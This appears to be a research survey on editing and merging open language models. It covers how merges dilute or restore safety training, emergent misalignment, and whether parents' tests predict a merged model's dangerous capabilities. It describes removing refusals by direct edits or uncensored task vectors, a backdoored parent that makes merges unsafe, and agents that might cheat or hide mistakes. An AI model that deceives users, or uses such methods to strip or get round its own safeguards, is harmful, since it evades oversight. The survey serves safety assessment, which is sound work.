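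Llama 2's largest gain was on epistemic reasoning, but it may not reflect better reasoning. An edit chosen on labelled examples can raise a score just by changing which label the model gives more often. The test has two possible labels, and GPT-J and a third model, Roberta, both scored exactly 37.1% before the edit, as they would if both gave the same label every time. Always giving the other label would score 62.9%, almost the same as Llama 2's 63.4% after the edit.

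LASER slightly worsened GPT-J's general language modeling, raising its perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. Each task also needs its own search and its own edited copy of the model.

Later work supports the basic effect. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports consistent findings for deep feed-forward layers. In *Compress to Impress* (2025), Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, a team that includes one of LASER's inventors, made the search up to 52 times faster by using gradients on 100 examples to pick the matrices. They report gains of up to 24.6 points, but they again tested GPT-J and Roberta, so their results are weak evidence that LASER would help a current model.

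### Going past the fine-tuned model

Another way to improve a model is extrapolation, which extends the weight change made by its last stage of training. It treats that change as a task vector, multiplies it by a coefficient c greater than 1, and adds the result to the checkpoint from before that stage. At c = 1.3, every weight moves 30% further than training moved it. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) applies this to alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, and reports improvements in published models of various sizes. Choosing c for a 7-billion-weight model takes one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

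Extrapolation can help only if the developer stopped training too early. The Llama 3 transfers by Cao and colleagues and the Qwen3 merges by Lan and colleagues mostly did best at multipliers of about 1 or lower, which suggests that developers often don't stop too early. Extrapolation also amplifies everything else that changed during training, including any unwanted behaviors.

### Changing dispositions

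A factual edit depends on a key, such as the name of a tower. A disposition like sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, has no single key because it can appear in a conversation about anything. To apply ROME to moral judgements, *CounterMoral* (2026) takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. Such an edit targets the judgement of one action, which is much narrower than changing the model's values.

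Weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), changes the whole model instead. It starts with two small fine-tuning runs from the same model, one on examples of the wanted behaviour and one on examples of its opposite. Subtracting one result from the other gives a direction, which one can add to the model at any strength c:

W_new = W + c(W_wanted − W_opposite).

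The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever both runs learned, such as the topic and format of the examples. Subtracting a single task vector, as Ilharco and colleagues did to make GPT-2 less toxic, involves no second run that could cancel these.

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it processes text. In situations unlike the training examples, weight steering could often change behaviour more before general ability began to decline. It also partly reversed sycophancy that a model had developed while learning another task, and kept most of the improvement on that task. The main side effect is that general ability declines when the steering strength, c, is high, so users have to test several values. *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, treats activation steering, LoRA and fine-tuning as forms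 of weight update, which would make these methods more similar than they look.

Weight steering takes more training than fine-tuning a model once on the wanted behaviour, because it needs two runs and two sets of examples. In return, the user can adjust the strength of the change afterwards without further training. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) takes another approach to sycophancy that also relies on training. It finds the internal features linked to the behaviour and then fine-tunes the weights.

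Published work also finds that small direct edits can largely remove refusals from many open chat models.

### Facts, skills and dispositions compared

| What the edit changes | Size of the effect | Reliability | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The model gives the new answer in about 55% to 70% of realistic tests | Fair for a few edits, poor after hundreds or thousands with the older methods | Gradient descent on one list of numbers per fact |
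| A skill | With LASER, 11 to 14 points in factual recall for GPT-J but 2 to 2.5 for Llama 2 | Varies by task and model | Labelled examples and a search for each task |
| A disposition | Can be large, and can extend to unfamiliar situations | Depends on the strength, with a loss of general ability if it is too high | For weight steering, two small fine-tuning runs |

Dispositions are probably easier to change than skills because the model can already behave in either way. A sycophantic model can usually disagree with a user if asked to, so an edit only has to make disagreement more likely. A similar edit won't let a model solve problems it has never learned to solve. LASER fits this explanation, since the facts it recovered were already in the weights. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, this means that direct editing can change the model's trained behaviour more easily than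 it can extend the model's abilities.

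## What happens to safety behaviour when models are merged?

A direct edit changes a model's dispositions on purpose, but a merge can change them by accident. Someone who combines a chat model with a mathematics model may be thinking only about mathematics. At least three different behaviours go by the name of safety:

- Refusing harmful requests. Testers usually send a fixed list of such requests and count how many the model answers.
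- Avoiding toxic text. A model can refuse to help with a crime and still produce insults about an ethnic group.
- Honesty. Most tests measure whether a model makes things up, or whether its confidence matches its accuracy. They seldom measure deliberate deception.

A merge can preserve one of these and damage another, so a single safety score can be misleading.

### Why averaging can dilute safety training

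Developers add most of these behaviours late, during post-training. What averaging does to them depends on where the parents branched off. Call the pretrained weights B, the change from safety training s, and the change from training on mathematics m. If the mathematics model came straight from the pretrained model, averaging it with the chat model gives

½(B + s) + ½(B + m) = B + ½s + ½m,

which keeps only half of the safety change. If the mathematics training started from the chat model instead, both parents contain s:

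½(B + s) + ½(B + s + m) = B + s + ½m.

Now the merge keeps the whole safety change and loses safety only if m disturbs it, which does happen. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary school mathematics, and the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 11.3% to 28.3%.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions, the simplest kind of dilution. Toxicity rose as the pretrained model's share increased, but scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. No merged model was less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone could already download.

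The same merges made the models less overconfident. On the science test GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a calibration error of 0.320, meaning its confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average. A merge with 70% of the instruction-tuned model cut this to 0.065. It also answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, more than either parent (31.5% and 29.1%). Diluting post-training made these models worse on toxicity but improved their calibration, which is one part of honesty.

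A behaviour learned late isn't always the first one lost in a merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, one to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and the other to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale. The refusing model refused 88.0% of the disguised requests, and merges that weighted the two models equally refused 81% to 85%. The grading model was right 77.0% of the time, but no merge scored above 12.9%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the merged models had probably often stopped giving a grade.

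The weight changes from refusal training were four to five times as large in every layer, partly because that model had seen about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data, refusal became weaker, but grading still did not recover. The best merge for grading reached 20.0% and refused only 29.2% of the disguised requests. The size of the changes explains part of the result, but the finer judgement also seems more fragile. The experiment tested only one pair of behaviours in a very small model.

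### One badly aligned parent

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that merged models inherited their source models' misalignment along with their expertise. The researchers merged models using several popular methods, gave the merged models a fixed set of prompts, and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to label the answers. To address the problem, they generated safety examples and added them to the data used for choosing the merging coefficients, so that the search optimised for alignment as well as expertise.

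More recent work supports the warning for some parent models but not others. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models by adding task vectors to three chat models. Each task vector came from either a mathematics fine-tune or an "uncensored" version whose maker had removed most refusals. They then sent the merged models 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed.

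| Chat model | Harmful answers before merging | With the uncensored task vector, coefficient 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 59% |

With Qwen2.5, a coefficient of 0.2 gave 26% and a coefficient of 1 gave 61%, so the damage grew roughly in step with the coefficient. In plain task arithmetic, a coefficient of 1 adds the whole task vector to the chat model, which recreates the uncensored model instead of merging the two. The results at 0.2 and 0.6 are therefore better evidence of what happens when someone merges an unsafe model with a safe one.

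The effect of the mathematics task vector depended on the chat model. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 appeared to become safer, with harmful answers falling as low as 9% and 7%. Ma and colleagues traced most of this improvement to the way the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text, so it probably wasn't real. Mistral, which was already weakly aligned, gave harmful answers to between 51% and 65% of requests after either kind of merge. A harmless parent can therefore cause about as much damage as an uncensored one if the chat model's refusals are weak.

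A parent model can also be worse than uncensored. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used published adapters for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Models with these adapters also gave misaligned answers to general questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with either the financial one or a harmless one. The table shows how much of the general misalignment remained in Qwen2.5. For the merge with the financial adapter, 100% is the level expected from a weighted average of the two parents' rates.

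| Partner's share of the merge | Misaligned partner | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

Merging the misaligned adapter in equal parts with a harmless one removed nearly all of the general misalignment, although the merge still contained half of the weight change that had caused it. When Zhou and Rodolà used a strongly aligned adapter at its original size, instead of scaling it to match the misaligned one, a 10% share was enough to remove the misalignment. But when both parents had the same fault, the merge had it too, even though the parents had learned it from different data.

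The uncensored task vector did far more damage at similar strengths, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine how much of a bad disposition survives. One possible reason is that refusal tests are easier to fail. A model fails one by complying with a request, and some of the requests are borderline, whereas it scores as misaligned only if it says something harmful in reply to an ordinary question.

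Merging also reduced the general misalignment more than the specific harm that the adapters had learned. With a 40% share of the harmless adapter, the merged Qwen2.5 kept 10% of its general misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Someone who tested this merge only with general questions might conclude that nearly all the harmful behaviour was gone.

The merging method made a substantial difference in only one of these two studies. With a 10% share of a harmless adapter, linear merging kept 85% of the general misalignment in Qwen2.5, while TIES kept 48%. The four methods Ma and colleagues tested gave results within 3.5 points of each other, but each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve. When several models are merged, this sign resolution could just as well remove good behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà found that TIES also weakened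 trained behaviour.

### Merging to restore safety

Djuhera and colleagues used merging to repair the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to a chat model's safety. SafeMERGE changes only the layers that seem to have drifted:

1. For each layer, subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. The difference stands for the direction of safety training.
2. Train a separate adapter on safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with safe replies. The researchers tried between 100 and 2,500 examples.
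3. Measure how closely each layer of the user's fine-tuned adapter follows the safety direction. If the similarity is below a threshold, average that layer with the same layer of the safety adapter. Otherwise leave it alone.

The table compares this with two alternatives for models fine-tuned on school mathematics. The rate of harmful answers is the share of answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe on one of two test sets.

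| Version | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Fine-tuned with safety examples mixed in | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| All weights merged with a chat model | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
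| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

Merging all the weights lowered Qwen2.5's mathematics score by more than eleven points, while SafeMERGE did not lower it. Across four models and two subjects, SafeMERGE scored at most 0.4 points below ordinary fine-tuning, and scores for instruction following and general knowledge stayed within half a point of the original model's. These results depended on choosing layers by the direction of their change. Choosing them by distance instead reduced Llama's mathematics score to 42.1%.

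The gain over mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data is much smaller, at 2.4 to 3.7 points in the table. The best threshold varied from model to model, and the researchers compared thresholds on one of the harm tests they also used for their results, so those results may be slightly inflated. SafeMERGE still requires someone to train the safety adapter, though the same adapter works for many fine-tuned versions of a model. It is most useful to people who already have a fine-tuned model and don't want to train it again.

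Two other repair methods work in some cases. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) adds an alignment task vector to medical and financial versions of Llama 3, and reports much better safety with little or no loss in those subjects. Ma and colleagues removed the part of a task vector that pointed along directions linked to refusal. This cut the uncensored Qwen2.5 merge's harmful answers from 46% to 18%, with no loss in mathematics. But it barely helped when the uncensored parent had lost its refusals through further training (47% to 45%), so a method that repairs one kind of damage may not repair another. Song and Zheng also point out that subtracting an alignment task vector can remove safety training.

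### Balancing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

A developer who wants a model to be helpful, honest and harmless usually mixes training data for each quality. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared this with training separate models and merging them. They made five versions each of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, using preference data for different qualities or pairs of qualities. They then tested twelve existing merging methods, three ways of mixing the data, and RESM, their own merging method based on singular vectors.

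Their harmlessness score is the average of two tests. SaladBench checks whether answers are safe, and OR-Bench checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher is better on both. The results for Llama 3 were:

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Helpfulness | Honesty | SaladBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
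| Plain average of the five models | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |

The researchers report an average relative gain of 15.0% for RESM and 10.2% for the best data mixture. Most of RESM's lead comes from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. If harmlessness were measured on SaladBench alone, the gain would be 2.9% for RESM and 2.5% for the data mixture, and the plain average would beat both with 3.3%. Refusing fewer harmless requests helps users, but it is not the same as giving fewer harmful answers, and on SaladBench RESM did slightly worse than the original model.

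The pattern was different for Mistral. Every merge scored higher than the original on SaladBench but lower on honesty, a test of how often a model makes things up. Honesty fell from 62.2 to between 56.1 and 61.8. The best data mixture kept it at 62.1, so merging was the worse choice for someone who cared most about honesty. These merges avoided the most severe dilution because all five parents came from the same chat model.

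### What single-turn refusal tests miss

Most of these results come from sending a model one request and classifying one reply. A model can do well on such a test because it no longer works. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, merged a safety-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from the same family. The safety-tuned parent scored 0.08 on a test of harmful answers, where lower is safer, and the reasoning parent scored 0.46. The TIES and DARE merges scored 0.02 and 0.00, but they solved less than 1% of school mathematics problems because their output had collapsed. Linear averaging produced a working model, but it scored 0.31 for harm and did worse than either parent on the reasoning and knowledge tests overall. The researchers' own method matched the safe parent's 0.08 and kept most of the reasoning ability, but it needs gradients on sample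 data for both safety and reasoning.

Benchmarks can also miss less obvious damage to a model's writing. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and reports that merging them to suit human preferences can cause their text to degenerate even when overall performance appears to improve.

Testing a model on a fixed list of requests is also a poor guide to how well it resists attempts to get round its refusals. Ma and colleagues found that models that looked equally safe on the fixed list differed widely against such attempts, and much of the weakness was there before merging.

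The biggest gap is that none of these studies gave a merged model tools and a long task, or tested whether it would deceive someone to reach a goal. The emergent misalignment experiments come closest, but they record only a model's reply to a single question. An agent might refuse every request on a standard list and still cheat on a programming task or hide a mistake from its user. Safety training for agents is also newer than training for refusals, and a developer may apply it to only one of the models that are later merged. Averaging would then keep only part of the change that training made. Researchers could test whether this happens in practice by running the parents and the merge through the same simulated jobs, with opportunities to cheat.

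## Can tests of the parents predict a merged model's dangerous capabilities?

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether people could make an open-weight model dangerous by merging its fine-tuned versions. Twelve have been published, the same number that each base model had in the study by Hitit and colleagues. A merge can include or leave out each version, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and 4,083 of these contain at least two versions. At an hour per merge, testing them one after another would take 170 days. Hitit and colleagues tested at most 76 combinations per base model with each method, less than 2% of the total.

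The actual number of possible merged models is much larger, because each set of parents allows many recipes. If each of the twelve versions has its own coefficient, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are about 3.1 trillion recipes. *SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) points out that with some methods the order of merging matters too. Someone who merges four parents one at a time can choose from 24 orders, and a choice of three methods at each of the three steps brings the total to 648 plans.

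Nobody can test all of these, so the assessor needs a rule for predicting a merge from tests of its parents. Three rules seem reasonable:

- A merged model scores somewhere between its parents on every test. The parents' scores then give both a lower and an upper limit.
- A merged model never beats its best parent on any test. The parents' scores then give an upper limit, which is what matters most for dangerous capabilities.
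- A merged model can combine skills that no parent had together. Testing the parents on a task that needs all of those skills then gives no upper limit.

### Does a merge score between its parents?

The Japanese mathematics experiment did not follow this rule. Depending on the recipe, some merges of the same three parents scored below all three, while others scored up to 22 points above the best parent.

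When a merged model does score between its parents, their scores can be too far apart to predict its score usefully. Hu and colleagues merged the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version and tested how well the merged models followed instructions. The pretrained model scored 7.8% and the instruction-tuned one 73.0%. A merge weighted 90% towards the instruction-tuned model scored 39.2%, well below the 66.5% that a weighted average of the parents' scores would give. Behaviour can also change abruptly, as it did in the Chimera merges when R1's share passed 0.504, so it is risky to test a few shares and guess the results for the rest.

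### Can a merge beat its best parent?

A merged model can outscore both parents, even on a broad test of knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, the pretrained Qwen2.5 3B scored 32.1% and the instruction-tuned version 32.8%, but Hu and colleagues' best merge of the two reached 37.8%. With the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3, the parents scored 49.4% and 47.8% and the best merge 51.9%. The researchers picked the best merges after seeing the scores, but all nine SLERP merges they tried with this Gemma model beat both parents, so a lucky choice of how much of each parent to use can't explain that result.

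These gains are mostly small. The best tool-calling merges, for example, beat their parents by two to four points. For a skill that at least one parent already has, an assessor could treat the best parent's score plus about five points as a rough ceiling. That margin might sometimes be too small, since one of Hitit and colleagues' merges gained 13% over the original model on one test of physical reasoning.

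### Can a merge combine skills that no parent had together?

This is the most worrying possibility, and there is good evidence for it with harmless skills. The Japanese mathematics merge is one example, and Crisostomi reports similar results in Romanian, Dutch and German. Merging an English mathematics model with a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for the target language gave accuracy 10 to 20% above both parents. The search for a good merge took about a day on one gaming graphics card. *LoRA Soups* (2024) reports that combining a mathematics adapter with a code adapter let a model solve new problems that needed both skills, and that the gain was larger than the two separate gains would suggest.

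A merged model can be much more likely than either parent to complete a task, even if merging weakens every skill. Suppose a task has two independent steps. One parent does the first step correctly 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the other parent has the opposite strengths. Each parent then completes the task 9% of the time. A merge that does each step correctly 70% of the time completes it 49% of the time. The merge is 20 points worse than the better parent on each step, but more than five times as likely to finish the task. An assessor who tested the parents only on the whole task would see each of them fail 91% of the time.

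Some abilities don't combine this way. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An oracle trained on two tasks together was good at auditing other models, while oracles trained on only one of the tasks were weak at it. No weighted merge of two single-task oracles matched the jointly trained one. The mathematics and language parents probably combined well because each already had a working skill, whereas strong auditing ability emerged only when one model trained on both tasks. This explanation is tentative because the study tested only one kind of ability.

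If it is right, the assessor should break a dangerous task into parts and test each parent on every part. A merge is a concern when its parents can do all the parts between them, even if each parent fails the whole task. The assessor can use these results to choose which of the 4,083 merges to build and test, but must first know what the parts are.

The purpose of a merge doesn't reliably indicate what the merged model can do. Abrantes and colleagues found that merges made by their evolutionary search kept important abilities that the search was not selecting for. Someone who merges a biology model into a chatbot to improve its answers to students could therefore carry over hazardous knowledge without noticing.

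### The direct evidence on hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues merged the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B with its instruction-tuned version in nine proportions, and did the same for Qwen2.5 7B. They tested the merged models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and on ToxiGen, which concerns hateful statements about groups of people. A higher WMDP score means more hazardous knowledge, while a higher ToxiGen score means a safer model.

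| Share of the instruction-tuned version | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 56.2% | 43.2% | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 43.2% | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| 30% | 57.8% | 43.2% | 60.8% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 43.3% | 62.1% | 58.5% |
| 70% | 58.5% | 54.6% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| 90% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| 100% (instruction-tuned) | 56.4% | 86.4% | 58.4% | 82.8% |

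Scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed, with every Qwen merge between 60% and 63%. But 15 of the 18 merges scored above both parents, by up to 2.4 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen. Neighbouring merges are almost the same model, so these are not 15 independent results. The best merges of the same two models also beat their parents on MMLU-Pro by similar amounts, 1.9 and 2.3 points. A gain of two points is unlikely to matter to anyone planning an attack, and merging seems to have made the models slightly better at multiple-choice questions in general rather than at hazardous knowledge in particular.

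The ToxiGen scores changed far more. Moving 10% of the way back to the pretrained model erased about two-thirds of Gemma's advantage over that model and all of Qwen's. An assessor who assumed that a merge with 90% of a safe model would be about 90% as safe would have greatly overestimated its safety.

It is less clear what those scores measure. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but the standard version in the testing software they used has the model label statements as hateful or not. Gemma's score barely moved from 43.2% until the instruction-tuned share passed 50%, as one would expect if the model gave every statement the same label. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a lost ability to label statements rather than a greater tendency to write hateful text.

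### The "safety floor" argument

Hu and colleagues argue that any merge between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which they call a "safety floor". They reason that anyone can already download the pretrained model, so the merge adds no new risk.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the model being public, and the paper's results don't quite support it. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen than the pretrained model, and most showed slightly more hazardous knowledge. These differences are small enough that the practical point still holds for these two models. It is also easier to defend because the instruction-tuned version is public too and people can remove its refusals in other ways. A bad actor who can already get a capable, compliant model gains little from a slightly less cautious merge.

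The argument fails when someone merges two specialists. Suppose one model has learned a hazardous subject and another has learned to carry out long tasks with software tools. Their shared base model has neither skill, so testing it gives no limit on what a merge of the two could do. Evaluators could instead treat the more dangerous parent as the floor, since it is also public. This works fairly well for tasks one parent can already do alone, because merging seldom improves a finished skill by more than a few points. It doesn't work for tasks that need both parents' skills, as the experiments with mathematics in other languages show.

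WMDP would probably miss this kind of danger because it tests whether a model knows certain facts, but combining specialists matters most for tasks with several steps. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model also know nearly the same facts, so merging them could add little knowledge. A more informative experiment would merge two specialists with complementary skills and test the result on a long task that stands in for a dangerous one. It would compare the merged model with each parent and with a model trained on both skills.

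### Predicting scores statistically

Researchers have also tried to predict merged models' scores without a fixed rule, by finding patterns in models that people have already tested. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used results for 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, along with records of which models came from which parents. Their method gives each model u a list of numbers m_u and each test question i a list x_i, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

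σ(m_u · x_i),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It fits these lists to known results, but adds a penalty proportional to ‖m_u − m_v‖² for every parent u and child v. Related models therefore get similar lists, and a new model with few or no results of its own can borrow from its relatives.

They compared this with averaging the results of a model's close relatives, which amounts roughly to assuming that a merge scores between its parents. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

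| Models predicted | Number in the test | Lineage method | Average of relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of Qwen2.5 7B, half of them merges | 18 | 0.719 | 0.367 |
| All kinds of leaderboard models, a third of them merges | 200 | 0.579 | 0.523 |

A correlation of 0.719 accounts for about half of the variation between models, and 0.579 for about a third. With only 18 models, the true value of the higher correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Averaging relatives' scores predicted instruction following especially poorly in the Qwen family, with a correlation of 0.175, but did better on reasoning over long stories, with 0.612. Fine-tuning and merging apparently change how a model follows instructions more than they change its harder reasoning.

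Tamura and colleagues give no average error in percentage points, which an assessor would need. If a method predicted every score ten points too low, its predictions could still correlate perfectly with the actual scores. The method is suited to choosing promising models from a long list, but an assessor has to know whether any of them crosses a dangerous level. The results also mix merges with ordinary fine-tuned models, so they don't show how well the method works for merges alone.

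Other work tries to predict whether particular parents will merge well. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, took 824 factual questions that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong and trained a separate adapter to correct each one, succeeding with 639. They merged each adapter with random sets of the others and counted how often its new fact survived. Facts that the original model had come closer to getting right survived more often, and measures of the adapters' size were poor predictors. A similar pattern appeared in 81 adapters for whole tasks. If this holds for hazardous knowledge, merging should spread a subject that the base model has partly learned more easily than one it has barely learned. That would give developers a reason to filter dangerous material out of pretraining data, but nobody has tested whether it works this way.

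Rahamim and colleagues conclude that how well an adapter merges depends mainly on the adapter itself. Some adapters survived whatever they were merged with. This would help an assessor, because testing twelve fine-tunes is much easier than testing their 4,083 combinations. But the evidence comes mainly from one merging method and from adapters that each taught a single fact.

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the partner and the merging method both matter. They fine-tuned CLIP image models on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and used 28 measurements of the parents to predict how much accuracy each merge would keep. For pairs that included a task left out when fitting the predictor, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.45 to 0.70. Similar gradients in the two parents were the best sign of a good merge. Even for these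 small image classifiers, predicting how good a merge would be was much harder than predicting which of two merges would be better. The correlation fell to about 0.15 when they fitted the predictor to the accuracy itself instead of only to the ranking of pairs.

Prediction may be more practical for large language models. Bolton and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian developer, trained a program on 240 merges of 7-billion-weight models to predict which of three merging methods would work best. It bases its predictions on how similar the parents' weights and outputs are, so nobody has to build and test every candidate. On average, its choices closed 65.0% of the gap between a specialist and a model from another field, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. The program also worked on merges of 111-billion-weight models without further training. Bolton and colleagues used it for code,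 mathematics, languages and tool use, but an assessor could try training such a program on hazard scores and using it to find the merges most worth testing.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a formula that predicts a merged model's loss from its size and number of parents. Most of the gain comes from the first few parents, and merges differ less from one another as parents are added. This suggests testing small merges first. Only 286 of the 4,083 combinations have two or three parents, and these merges dilute each parent's skills less. But one ability can change suddenly even if average loss changes smoothly, so the formula doesn't show that the larger merges are safe.

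None of these prediction studies tested dangerous capabilities. They predict scores on ordinary benchmarks, image classification or loss, and most look at how much of the parents' existing skill survives merging. They offer little help in predicting whether a merged model can do a task that no parent can do. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can deliberately build a parent that passes safety tests but makes a merged model unsafe.

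### Does worst-case fine-tuning also cover merging?

A developer can estimate the most dangerous model anyone could make from its release instead of predicting the result of each merge. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), tests before an open release should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications, including fine-tuning. Merging belongs in that range, but OpenAI tested only further training.

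*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to train one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and they removed the model's refusals. They then checked whether either version reached the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

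Neither version reached the High level. Both generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that level. In four outside biology tests, the biology version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from using a browser. The cybersecurity version improved only slightly on professional hacking puzzles, within the margin of error. Like every other model tested, it solved none of the realistic simulated networks without hints.

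There is a good argument that these results also limit what merging could have done at the time. An attacker with several million dollars could train one model on all the skills a merge would combine. Joint training usually beats merging on the skills it covers, as it did in the PaLM-2 tests.

The argument holds only if the attacker has data as good as the parents' training data. The Japanese mathematics merge beat fine-tuning on the same thousand problems, probably because others had already trained its parents on much larger datasets. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill. They also trained for biology and cybersecurity separately, so their results are weaker evidence about a task that needs both. Their estimate was probably close to a true upper limit for merges of models available in August 2025, but a merge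 might exceed it.

The limit becomes less reliable as people publish new fine-tunes of the same model. Their developers may use better data, a better training method, or the answers of a much stronger model. Merging can also combine training that many groups paid for. If ten groups each spend $1 million fine-tuning gpt-oss for different jobs, the parents have received $10 million of training in total, more than the attacker in OpenAI's test could spend. The person merging them would pay almost none of that $10 million, though interference would waste some of the training.

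Wallace and colleagues warn of a similar problem with successive open releases, where each adds little risk over the last but the total becomes dangerous. A developer who compares each new model only with those already public could miss this increase, so Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well. The same problem applies to fine-tunes, but their makers are often individuals or small groups who never run hazard tests.

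Repeating the assessment when an important new parent appears would take much less work than starting again. A thirteenth fine-tune adds 4,095 possible merges, but only 12 of them are pairs. An assessor could test the new model on each part of a dangerous task, then build the pairs in which the two parents cover each other's weaknesses. A bad result would come too late to stop the new model's release, but a hosting site could still decline to distribute it, and defenders would have some warning.

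## What share of open-model derivatives comes from merging?

Merged models made up about 2% of the derivatives recorded on Hugging Face in early 2026 and a little over 1% of downloads in 2025. Both figures depend on labels that are often missing and sometimes wrong.

### Counting the models

The most recent large count is in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They collected the records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026, and used the parent models named in those records to work out which model came from which.

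| Kind of derivative | Number | Share | Share without quantized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 41.4% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 | 37.3% | 46.1% |
| Quantized | 124,908 | 19.1% | – |
| Merged | 14,455 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Total | 653,042 | 100% | 528,134 models |

Quantized copies add no abilities, so 2.7% is the better figure for how often people merge when they want to change what a model does.

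The categories and the 61,386 base models that Wei and colleagues also list add up to 714,428, which is 29,289 more than the 685,139 models in the network. The paper reports 29,286 models that have both a parent and a descendant, so the researchers probably counted these twice, once as derivatives and once as base models. If so, the mismatch doesn't affect merging's share.

The network also has 682,785 parent-child links. If each derivative that isn't a merge has one recorded parent, the merged models account for the remaining 44,198 links, or about three parents each.

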